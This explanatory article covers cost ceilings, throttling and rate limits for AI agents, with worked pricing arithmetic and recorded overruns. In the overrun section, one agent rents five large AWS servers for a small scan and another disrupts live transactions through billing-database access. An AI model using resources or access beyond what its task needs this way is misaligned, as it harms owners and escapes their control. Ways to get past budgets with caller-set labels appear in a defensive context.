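# Spending and usage ceilings for AI agents, with automatic throttling and revocation

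## How an agent spends money and capacity

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as searching the web or running a command, and using the result to choose the next one. Most agents run on services that charge by use, so every step costs the agent's owner money. Every step also uses computing capacity that the service could have given another customer. A ceiling is a fixed or changing limit on how much money an agent may spend, how much text it may process, how long it may run, or how many calls it may make, in total or per unit of time. People set ceilings because an agent can make hundreds of calls with nobody watching, and because the cost of a long run grows faster than the number of steps.

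### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or place an order. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. What the model can do is produce a tool call, a structured piece of output that names an operation and supplies its arguments. A separate program, the host (engineers often call it the harness), then carries the operation out. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same steps:

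1. The host sends the model the task, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
3. The host runs the calls and appends both the calls and their results to the history.
4. The host sends the whole history to the model again, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The loop normally ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

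Most of the money is spent in step 4. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the host has to supply the full history every time. Some providers (the companies that run the models and bill for their use) will store the conversation on their own servers. Bolin explains that Codex does not use that option, partly because some customers want OpenAI to retain none of their data. Storing the conversation this way reduces network traffic, but the earlier text can still count as input on each later call.

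Some tools run outside the host. When a model calls Anthropic's web search, Anthropic's servers run it and may go through several rounds of searching and reading before the host receives a reply or any information about those searches.

### Tokens and prices

Providers count text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. An ordinary web page is roughly 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF form is perhaps 125,000. Input tokens are everything the host sends in a call, and output tokens, which cost more, are everything the model generates. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced Anthropic model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI lists the same prices for GPT-6.1 Sol. The larger GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much for both input and output.

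Some tools carry a charge of their own. Both companies ask $10 per 1,000 web searches, and the text that a search brings back counts as input on top of that. OpenAI also rents out containers, isolated environments where an agent can run code, at $0.03 to $1.92 per 20-minute session depending on their memory. The cost of a run is therefore:

**cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + tool charges**

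The token counts here are totals over every model call in the run. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens ($0.25) and 15,000 output tokens ($0.375), and an hour of running time adds $0.08, for a total of $0.705. Purchases the agent makes from other companies also count as tool charges, although they appear on a different bill.

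The input total includes text the user never typed, such as the tool descriptions sent with every call. Declaring Anthropic's browser tools alone adds about 6,600 tokens to each call. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the standing instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 12,800 tokens. Over a hundred calls, that adds up to 1.28 million input tokens, not counting the work itself.

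### Why long runs cost more than their length suggests

Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens, which the host sends again on every later call. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives the total input for N calls:

**N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2**

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study how an attacker could pad tool results to run up someone else's bill, but the same growth occurs in ordinary work. With P = 2,000, T = 1,000 and N = 20, the starting prompt accounts for 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens and the resent results for 1,000 × 190 = 190,000, so the run processes 230,000 input tokens. The last call, which contains the entire history, is only 21,000 tokens long, so the owner has paid for each of those tokens about eleven times on average.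 Doubling the run to 40 calls brings the total to 860,000, nearly four times as much.

The formula is a simplification, since real results vary in size. The model's own replies also join the history, so T should include them. N counts calls to the model, not tool calls. If the model requests five file reads in a single reply, the history goes through the model one more time, not five. This makes a large difference in practice. Park and colleagues found that, among runs with similar amounts of text in their history, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

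Providers reduce this growth with a discount called prompt caching. The provider saves its intermediate work on the beginning of a prompt and charges a much lower rate for that part if the next request begins with exactly the same text. On Sonnet 5.5, writing new text to the cache costs $2.50 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.20. The table below applies these prices to the example agent. It covers only input and assumes that all the earlier text is in the cache for every call.

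| Calls to the model | Input tokens | Bill without caching | Bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230,000 | $0.46 | $0.09 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $1.72 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $10.30 | $1.26 |
| 200 | 20,300,000 | $40.60 | $4.52 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longest run by almost 90%, but going from 100 calls to 200 still multiplies the discounted bill by 3.6, compared with 3.9 without the discount. Bolin's remark that cache hits make running the model "linear rather than quadratic" refers to computation. Each cached token still adds a small charge on every later call, and the number of these charges grows with the square of N. Cache reads cost half as much on GPT-6.1 Sol, which would lower the 200-call bill to about $2.51, but the bill would still grow in much the same way.

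Measurements of real agents agree with this. Park and colleagues found that cache reads made up as much as 73% of the cost of long runs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software problems and found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-round chat about code. They looked more closely at one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and cache reads were its largest expense in every phase of the work. (They call the growth of input "exponential". By the arithmetic above it is quadratic, which is slower, though still enough to surprise an owner.)

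The discount is also easy to lose. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the saved text must match from the very beginning of the prompt, so a change near the start makes everything after it count as new. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex caused cache misses by listing its tools in an inconsistent order. Caches expire too. At Anthropic's cheaper write rate, a cache lasts five minutes, so an agent that waits longer than that for a slow test may have to pay for its whole history again. In the example, the 100th call's input would then cost about $0.25, compared with about $0.02 for a cache read.

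Keeping the history to a fixed size slows the growth in input tokens. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares this with resending everything in a conversation that adds 500 tokens per turn. Resending everything uses about 6 times as many input tokens after 100 turns as holding the history to 4,000 tokens, and about 13 times as many after 200. Codex does something similar when its history passes a threshold, replacing the old text with a shorter version. However, the shortened history no longer matches the cache, and the host may discard something the agent needs later. Zhang and colleagues tested both compressing and deleting the history on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, using two providers. With compressed histories, the agents completed 10 tasks on one provider and 11 on the other; with deleted histories, they completed 2 on each.

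Nobody knows N before the run starts, either. When Bai and colleagues gave the same agent the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

### Host, gateway and provider

A provider knows whom to bill because each request carries a credential, usually an API key. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* defines the key as a unique code that identifies a customer's requests, and Google Cloud's *API Keys Overview* adds that keys tie requests to a project for quotas and billing. Anyone who gets hold of a working key can usually spend its owner's money. Someone can count the spending and stop it at three places between the agent and the bill.

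The task, the history, the tool calls and their results all pass through the host. It can decline to run a tool call, shorten a result before resending it, or end the loop. Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should control what history is resent, since it decides what goes into the next request. But a host counts only its own runs, so two hosts that share a key don't have each other's totals. A host also can't intervene between searches that a provider runs on its own servers.

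A gateway is a server between the host and the paid services. Anthropic describes one for Claude Code in which each developer signs in with a personal credential, and the gateway checks the developer's budget and forwards the request under the organisation's own key. Anthropic says a gateway also provides usage records by developer or team and keeps the provider key on the server. This gives the organisation a usage total across many hosts and one place to refuse requests. The total excludes anything that bypasses the gateway, such as commands the host runs on its own machine. Anthropic's gateway also requires a person to sign in through a browser, so an automated build system has to connect to the provider directly.

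The provider counts every request on the account, whichever host sent it, and bills from that count. It can refuse requests or disable a key. It has no record of what the agent spent with other companies, and its only record of what a command did on the customer's machine is the text the host sends back.

Providers also limit use for their own reasons. Anthropic's *Rate limits* distinguishes spend limits, which cap an organisation's monthly cost, from rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute and help share capacity among customers. A rate limit is a poor guide to spending because cached input costs money but does not count towards Anthropic's standard limit on input tokens. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can process 10 million if 80% of them are read from the cache. At Sonnet 5.5 prices, that input costs at least $5.60 a minute.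 At that speed, an agent system would reach the Start tier's $500 monthly cap in about an hour and a half without exceeding the rate limit.

### Ceilings and permissions

A permission lets an agent do something, and a ceiling limits how much of it the agent may do. In OpenAI's key settings, an owner assigns permissions to individual keys but sets monthly spend limits on a project or the whole organisation. If an agent has permission to search the web at $0.01 per search, a ceiling of 100 searches a day limits its search charges to $1 a day. With the permission alone, the agent could run 100,000 searches, costing $1,000. Each search reduces the agent's budget, meaning the amount still available under the ceiling, but leaves its permission unchanged. An agent is in much the same position as one without permission only when its budget reaches zero.

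Tool permissions and spending ceilings cannot replace each other. Approving a tool does not limit what its results will cost once they enter the history, so an agent permitted to use only a single document reader could still produce the 200-call bill in the table. A one-dollar ceiling will not stop an agent with write access from deleting a database, because the deletion costs almost nothing.

Owners also have options between letting an agent's spending continue and ending the run. Throttling slows the agent's calls, delays them or makes them cheaper, but leaves its access in place. Revocation withdraws the agent's right to use a tool or credential, and the agent cannot regain that right by slowing down or waiting.

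## What the recorded overruns show

An overrun is spending by an agent that its owner did not intend and would have refused if asked beforehand. A company that budgets $40,000 for agents to rewrite an old program and pays $40,000 has had no overrun, but someone who expects a task to cost $5 and pays $235 has had one. Overshoot is spending beyond a ceiling before enforcement takes effect. It can only happen where there is a ceiling, and several of the owners described below had none.

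The definition of an overrun depends on what the owner wanted, so a bill alone isn't enough to identify one. Somebody has to complain, and the records are mostly complaints.

### Khan's catalogue

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, gathered 110 entries covering 2023 to April 2026 from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, where users report faults and request features. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported unintended costs. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. A further 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline. The paper also presents Khan's own budget software and uses these entries to argue for it.

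Khan started from agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered some limit on cost or tokens or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and catalogued an issue if it reported a loss in dollars or a multiplied token count, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem. Most entries came from a broad search with about 950 results, which a language model narrowed down before a person read those that remained. A person found another 33 by searching directly.

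A second coder, who had not seen the original labels, then sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The two coders agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%. (The three extra ratings belong to entries that Khan later renumbered.) Some agreement would happen by luck, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

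With these labels, chance alone would produce about 35% agreement, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.84. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.84 is a good result.

It does not confirm the number 63, though, because the coders' labels differ from the division into incidents, gaps, requests and borderline cases, which Khan calls an editorial grouping. The coders labeled 82 of the 110 entries as bugs. They had the most trouble separating unfixed bugs from feature requests, since an issue titled "Can we control X?" could be either. It is probably safer to say that roughly 60 to 80 of the entries report something going wrong.

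### Eight ways to overspend

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by mechanism. The counts below include the feature requests, so they are not counts of incidents.

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | A failed step runs again and again |
| Missing cost visibility | 22 | 9 | The owner or host has no spending figure, or a wrong one |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 | The text sent to the model keeps getting longer |
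| Storage | 13 | 5 | The way the agent stores data multiplies its costs |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 | The software has no working limit on total spending |
| Delegation | 11 | 6 | Several agents spend at once, without a reliable shared count |
| Silently dropped settings | 6 | 3 | An option the owner chose never takes effect |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | A file enters the history as an enormous block of text |

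Loops become expensive because each attempt costs too little to raise concern. An agent that retries every three seconds at three cents an attempt spends $864 a day. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop in compaction, the step that shortens a long history. Khan found at least ten more reports of the same fault, filed between August and December 2025.

Context can grow too large even without a loop. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that used a model to keep track of the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price, that call would cost $4. Shortening the text would reduce the context, but a maintainer of smolagents, another framework, explained that the project had decided against it because it "would introduce silent errors". In another case, a single image converted to text produced 31 times as much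 context as the model could accept.

Missing visibility costs nothing by itself, but any ceiling depends on a count of usage. Khan cites four reports in Pydantic AI, also an agent framework, of providers leaving some usage out of the figures they returned. A host that relies on those figures will let the agent keep running after it has spent its budget.

Where the software had no budget feature, some owners limited the number of steps instead. A step limit eventually stops a loop, but twenty steps can cost ten cents or fifty dollars depending on what the agent sends.

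One entry concerns a ceiling that was too low rather than overspending: an official Pydantic AI example that fails because of its own default token limit. Most of the amounts are modest. One user of Danswer, an open-source assistant for searching company documents, reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which makes up much of the catalogue's total in dollars.

### How far the counts go

Khan chose projects partly because they had budget failures, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often agents overrun their budgets. It also omits closed products such as Cursor, a popular coding tool, and any overruns that companies kept private. A firm that loses $50,000 has good reasons not to post about it on GitHub, which may be why the losses in the catalogue are so small.

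To check whether the search terms had produced the pattern, Khan took 20 other projects, ranked by stars, and read 186 of their 3,461 issues. Twelve of the projects had at least one qualifying issue, and the same four main mechanisms appeared. This is evidence that the problem is not limited to the original 21 projects. Twelve in 20 is not a failure rate, however, because a single qualifying issue is enough to count a project with thousands of users. Only one coder did this check, and only about 25 of the 63 qualifying issues (coincidentally the same number as the confirmed incidents) have evidence from the full discussion.

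The mechanism counts are less reliable than they look in the table. When a second coder assigned all 110 entries to the eight mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44, which is moderate agreement. The coders reliably recognised missing cost visibility (0.78) and media (0.65), but the other categories overlapped. For example, if an agent retries a failed step and each retry lengthens the history, both "retry loop" and "growing context" are correct. The counts of 27 for retry loops and 13 for growing context are therefore not good evidence that retries are twice as big a problem.

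The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 52 from 2025. The number of people running agents also grew, so these counts don't show that the problem is getting worse, and Khan does not claim a trend.

Khan also reports finding no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence that prevention is rare, because a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include prevented ones. The more informative finding is that fixes often arrived within a day or two of a report. Developers could solve these problems once they knew about them, but they learned of them only after a user had paid.

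### The $50,000 null value

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a much larger loss. The report draws on field observations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and by Google's threat researchers. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline from the case, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in detail, attributing the facts to Google Cloud and Mandiant.

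One overrun happened without an attacker. A global financial-services company was using an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger when the agent came across a corrupted null value, meaning a field with no usable content. The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 high-cost calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

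The calls averaged about $3.33 each, at a rate of at least four a second. That is expensive for a language model call, since $3.33 buys nearly 1.7 million input tokens at $2 per million. One agent could hardly send that much text four times a second while waiting for each reply, so it may have made many calls in parallel, or some of the money may have gone to services other than a model. Churchill does not identify the service that charged for the calls.

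The evidence for this case is fairly good. Mandiant investigates incidents professionally and had no obvious reason to invent this one, but the company is anonymous and the figures are round, so outsiders cannot check them. Pogorelec and Churchill both rely on the same report, so they are not independent evidence.

Churchill concludes that the agent needed limits on its spending and its rate of calls, which the host would check before each paid action. At the average rate, a $500 ceiling would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. But the agent could write directly to internal billing databases, so it could have disrupted transactions even in those 36 seconds.

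### The $47,000 loop

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with another story that appears in many discussions of agent costs. In late 2025, an engineering team deployed a research system with four specialised agents. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. The system had no stopping conditions, budget limits or real-time cost monitoring.

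Ye and Tan name neither the team nor the provider that sent the bill. Their only source is an article by Kusireddy on the website Tech Startups, dated 14 November 2025, whose title begins "AI agents horror stories". Ye and Tan did not investigate the incident, so their paper adds no evidence about it. They used the incident to introduce the problem their framework addresses.

The amount is possible. It comes to about $178 an hour, which buys 89 million input tokens at $2 per million. Two agents would use that many if together they sent a 200,000-token history to the model about seven times a minute. But the story has no invoice, named company or second witness behind it, so it is best treated as an anecdote. No important conclusion depends on it, because the Claude Code loop, which has a public report behind it, shows the same lack of an effective stop with a smaller bill.

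### What a ceiling needs

A ceiling has to apply to total spending over the whole task, because a check on each call alone would allow every three-cent retry. The total also has to include whatever the agent buys with its tools, as a case from May 2026 shows. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent scanning a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The job needed a server costing $5 to $10 a month, but the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. A ceiling on tokens or calls would have missed this spending, because an agent can rent a server with a single call and the charges continue while the agent does nothing.

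Speed matters just as much, because the amount an agent spends before anyone stops it is its spending rate multiplied by the delay. The table shows this amount for two delays, using the average rates in these cases.

| Case | Total bill | Duration | Spent in 10 minutes | Spent in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code loop | $235 | 4 days | $0.41 | $59 |
| Rented servers | $6,531 | 24 hours | $45 | $6,531 |
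| Clarification loop (anecdotal) | $47,000 | 11 days | $30 | $4,273 |
| Accounting agent | about $50,000 | under 1 hour | over $8,300 | the whole bill |

A person who reads an alert within ten minutes would have contained three of the four overruns. Only an automatic check would have been fast enough for the accounting agent. The one-day column is also realistic, because AWS logs a call within minutes but its cost reaches the billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). A ceiling that waits for billing data would not have helped the accounting agent's owner or the person who rented the servers.

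Owners also can't rely on the agent to decide when to stop. In the accounting case, the agent responded to a failed tool by trying harder, which is often what owners want. Something outside the model has to track attempts and spending, then hand the task to a person.

Khan argues that a limit on total spending contains the damage from all eight mechanisms. This is right as long as the limit works, but two of the mechanisms can make it fail. If the provider's usage figures are incomplete, the host will stop the agent too late, and software that silently drops settings may drop the limit itself. An owner can test for the second fault by setting the limit to a few cents, starting a task that costs more, and checking that the agent stops.

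## What a ceiling measures, whom it covers and how high it is set

An owner who sets a ceiling has to choose what it counts, which calls it covers and how high it goes. A bad choice can allow an overrun even if the software enforces the ceiling perfectly. A limit of 100 model calls doesn't prevent a single call from costing $50, and a limit of $10 per API key does little to limit total spending if the agent can create more keys.

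### What to count

Each kind of ceiling catches some overruns and misses others.

| Ceiling on | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Thousands of retries at three cents each | Heavy use of a service that charges nothing |
| Tokens | A history that keeps growing | A switch to a model that costs five times as much |
| Number of calls | A failed step that repeats | One call that sends 2 million tokens |
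| Elapsed time | A command that hangs | $50,000 of spending in under an hour |
| Rate | Four expensive calls a second | A slow loop that never ends |

The owner usually cares about money, but a spending ceiling requires working out what each call costs. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway that calculates this from token counts and listed prices. Cloudflare calls the result a best-effort estimate, and the limits apply only to models with known prices.

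Tokens are easier to count than spending, but on Claude Sonnet 5.5 an output token costs 50 times as much as one read from the cache. In 2,700 coding runs on Kimi K3, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost (Smékal, 2026, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*). Using fewer tokens can even cost more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to reread the removed material.

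A limit on calls is simple to add because it needs no price list, though a counter that updates late lets extra calls through. A run can stay within a call limit and still exceed a token limit. The most relaxed settings that Zhang and colleagues tested allow 30 calls and 200,000 input tokens per session. The 20-call run worked out earlier, with its 230,000 input tokens, would be within the limit on total calls but over the one on tokens. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends a separate cap on tool calls, since each one can add its own charge as well as more input.

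Rate limits are the easiest to mistake for a spending limit. The retry loop described earlier makes 20 calls a minute at three cents each, which comes to $864 a day. The lowest standard limit Anthropic lists for any model is 1,000 requests a minute, so the loop could run indefinitely without coming near it.

### Token buckets and fixed windows

A limit of 60 calls a minute might mean one call every second, or 60 at once followed by a wait. Anthropic warns that it may enforce such a limit as one request per second. Many services, Anthropic's among them, control bursts with an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to make a call, not pieces of text. It works like this:

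1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. It gains r permits a minute but never holds more than b.
3. Each call removes one permit and goes ahead.
4. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the call or holds it until a permit arrives.

The calls that pass in t minutes cannot outnumber the permits in the bucket at the start, which are at most b, plus those added since, which are at most r·t:

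**calls in t minutes ≤ b + r·t**

With b = 50 and r = 10, at most 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 calls pass in the first hour. An agent that never pauses gets 600 in each later hour, because it has used up the initial 50.

The slow loop, at 20 calls a minute, uses permits twice as fast as they arrive. It empties this bucket in five minutes and then continues at 10 calls a minute. At three cents a call, it spends $19.50 in the first hour and about $430 in the first day. The limit halves the loop's cost but doesn't stop it. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 failing to correct one record could still have spent up to about $2,170 in its first hour, based on 650 calls at its average price.

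A call can also use several permits. Anthropic limits input tokens per minute as well as requests, and under the token limit a permit does correspond to a token of text, which makes the terminology more confusing.

A fixed window is simpler. The service counts calls and resets the count to zero at the start of each minute. PyCurb, a rate-limiting library, gives an example with a limit of 100 calls a minute. A client sends 100 calls at 59.999 seconds and another 100 at 60.001, so 200 calls pass in about two milliseconds. A token bucket with b = 100 and r = 100 would let only 100 through in that time, although it could still pass 200 over a full minute. An owner who wants no more than 100 calls in any minute needs b + r to be at most 100, for instance b = 20 and r = 80. The owner could also use a sliding window, which Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared* describes as enforcing a limit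 on recent history. It always counts the last 60 seconds, so there is no boundary to exploit.

The gateway LiteLLM resets daily budgets at midnight UTC, so an agent that goes wrong at 23:50 could spend one day's budget before midnight and the next day's just after. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* recommends using several windows at once, such as $10 a day and $100 a month. The daily limit alone would allow $300 in a 30-day month.

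### Which calls a ceiling covers

The scope of a ceiling is the set of calls that count towards it. It may be a single call, or all the calls made in a run, in a day, to a tool, by an agent, with a key or by a whole organisation.

AWS recommends limits per cycle, per task and per day, checked before each call. A cycle is one pass through the agent loop. Suppose an owner sets the limits at $0.50 per cycle, $2 per task and $4,000 per day. A single call that sends $4 worth of text exceeds the per-cycle limit. A loop of three-cent retries stays under that limit on every pass, but the task limit stops it after 66 attempts. If a fault makes thousands of tasks cost $1.50 each instead of $0.30, only the daily limit will catch it. Per-cycle limits stop a runaway loop only if each pass is expensive, although AWS writes that they "catch individual runaway loops". To stop a loop of cheap passes, the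 owner needs a cutoff on the session's cumulative cost, which AWS also recommends.

A limit on one tool, such as 100 paid searches a day, doesn't cover what the agent buys elsewhere, and a limit on one key doesn't cover a second key. LiteLLM therefore lets an owner limit a person's total spending across all their keys, for example to $200 a month for each engineer's use of Claude Opus. An organisation-wide limit covers every key, but one faulty agent can use up everyone's share. To address this, Anthropic allows lower limits on workspaces, which are divisions of a customer's account. If the organisation may process 40,000 input tokens a minute and one workspace may use only 30,000, the others always have at least 10,000.

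Overlapping scopes need a rule for which limits apply. In version 1.94.0, LiteLLM began applying users' personal limits to work they did with a team's key. Anyone over their personal limit then could not spend the team's budget, even if plenty of it was left. They also lost access to most of the dashboard, because signing in to it used a team key as well. The next release reversed the change, so LiteLLM now applies only team limits to a team key, and a personal ceiling does not cover work done with one.

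### Labels that the caller supplies

Gateways often use a label on the request, such as a customer name or session number, to select which budget to charge. Cloudflare can give each distinct value of a label its own budget. If callers write the label themselves, they can get a new budget by changing its value. With a ceiling of c dollars per value, a caller who uses n values can spend n·c dollars.

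This can happen without any intent to cheat. LiteLLM's *Customers / End-Users* explains that Claude Code puts a block of identifiers, including one for the session, in a field that LiteLLM reads as the customer's ID. Every session then looks like a new customer and gets its own default budget. If that budget is $10 a month, 30 sessions can spend $300. The per-session limits in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, which are 25 calls and $5 in its example, have a similar weakness because the caller supplies the session ID. The call counter also expires after an hour by default, so a slow session may get another 25 calls.

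The remedy is to take the label from a source the caller cannot edit. LiteLLM can read the customer's ID from a signed login token and ignore any ID given in the request. If a gateway uses Cloudflare's login service, Cloudflare adds the authenticated user's ID itself. LiteLLM's *Customer Management* tells operators to have their own server authenticate the customer and choose the ID.

LiteLLM can also discard IDs it does not recognise, but the request still goes through and its cost counts towards the key and team instead, so those need their own ceilings. Arcjet advises using a stable identifier, which is sensible but not enough if the caller can invent it. Network addresses are harder to invent, but Appwrite, another maker of rate limiters, points out that everyone behind the same address then shares one budget.

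### Choosing a number from past runs

Most agent runs are fairly cheap, but a few are very expensive. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of 500 coding problems used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. An average is a poor basis for a ceiling on such costs, so owners can use a percentile instead. The 99th percentile is the amount that 99% of runs stay under. Estimating it takes many runs, since even 1,000 will include only about ten above it.

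The largest cost on record is an even less reliable guide, as *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows with time limits. Of the 69 agent loops in the paper's own catalogue, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. That had seemed enough because the test program needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt, but real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds. The software also checked the clock only between attempts, so one loop with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds.

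They replaced the old values with this formula:

**time limit = number of attempts × 90 seconds + reserve**

The 90 seconds is the 75th percentile of the measured attempts, 72.5 seconds, rounded up, and the reserve gives the agent time to write down what it has done. The maximum was rejected because a limit based on it would almost never take effect, and because it was unstable, rising from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds between two rounds of measurement while the 75th percentile stayed at 72.5. The evidence is thin, since the two rounds had only 31 completed attempts in total, but the reasoning is sound. The limit covers all ten attempts together, so short attempts make up for long ones, and a quarter of runs will not necessarily fail just because a quarter of attempts exceed the 75th percentile. The same percentile would be much too strict as a limit on each attempt.

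Past costs can also mislead if an earlier ceiling cut runs short. A run stopped at $2 is recorded as costing $2, even if it needed $5 to finish. Smékal first limited runs to 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them, mostly those with sparse task descriptions. Smékal then reran these with double the limit, and 108 succeeded. Some might have finished within 60 turns on a second try, since identical runs vary, but the old limit was clearly too low. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, raised two output limits after finding that the old ones cut off successful work by models that reason at length. An owner should therefore base the first ceiling on runs with a very high limit or none, and treat the cost of any run that hit a ceiling as unknown.

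Different kinds of work need different ceilings. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports what OpenAI's Codex spent on several sets of tasks. On 80 command-line tasks, one or two runs exceeded $5 at each effort setting, and the most expensive reached $12.66. On 57 tasks that involved operating apps, no run cost more than $0.55. A $5 ceiling would stop a few of the command-line runs, but on the app tasks a faulty agent could spend about nine times as much as the most expensive reported run before reaching it.

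A new task may have no usage history on which to base a ceiling. Human judgement of difficulty helps only a little. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the tasks experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The agents' own estimates are not much better, as every model they tested underestimated its token use. Smékal had more success with a method that learns from earlier tasks how costs change with the wording of the task and the effort setting, then uses one $0.11 trial run to find the price level of the new task. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the average cost of 90% of the settings. Ten trial runs reduced the multiplier only to 1.7. These figures come from five coding tasks and one model, and individual runs vary around the average, so a ceiling on each run needs a larger margin.

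### False stops against overruns

A false stop happens when a ceiling halts work that its owner would have wanted finished. Suppose a service makes 10,000 runs a day and 99% of legitimate runs cost less than $2. A $2 ceiling on each run stops about 100 legitimate runs every day. It also allows total spending of up to $20,000 a day, however little the runs normally cost.

Whether $2 is a good ceiling depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Assume that ten runs a day go wrong and spend until something stops them, and that the host saves each run's work, so a legitimate run can continue after a person approves more money. A false stop might cost $0.25 for a moment's attention, $5 for several minutes of someone's time, or $50 for a missed deadline. The table adds the cost of the false stops to the money the ten faulty runs spend. All figures are invented for illustration.

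| Ceiling per run | False stops a day | Daily loss at $0.25 per false stop | At $5 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 500 | $135 | $2,510 | $25,010 |
| $2 | 100 | **$45** | $520 | $5,020 |
| $6 | 10 | $63 | **$110** | $560 |
| $20 | 1 | $200 | $205 | **$250** |

The best ceiling is $2, $6 or $20, depending on the cost of a false stop. Raising it from $2 to $6 avoids 90 false stops and lets the ten faulty runs spend another $40 in total, so the increase is worthwhile if a false stop costs more than about $0.44. When interruptions are expensive and faults are rare, the best ceiling is probably higher than many owners expect.

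Some of the stopped runs would have failed anyway, which is an argument for a lower ceiling. When Bai and colleagues compared four runs of the same problem, accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost, and the expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Smékal's 108 successes out of 112 are evidence against a lower ceiling, but the agents in that study solved nearly all their tasks. On harder work, more of the expensive runs would probably fail. An owner can check this by comparing the success rates of cheap and expensive runs before deciding how many of those 100 stops are false.

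### Why a fleet needs its own ceiling

The $20,000 allowed by the $2 ceiling is far more than the service should ever need. If the average run costs $0.30, the expected total is $3,000 a day. Totals are also steadier than single runs, because cheap runs offset expensive ones. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) uses this to size a company's monthly budget so that the chance of exceeding it stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. Leaving out the salaries that it also covers, the calculation for N independent users or runs is:

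**ceiling = N·m + s·√N·(z + g(z² − 1)/(6√N))**

Here m is the average cost, s is the standard deviation (how much costs vary), and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. The skewness g measures how far the tail stretches upwards. For 10,000 runs with m = $0.30 and s = $0.50, the ceiling is about $3,080, and skewness hardly changes it. Skewness matters more in small groups. For 20 engineers who each use $300 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $300 and a skewness of 2, it raises the ceiling from $8,207 to about $8,380.

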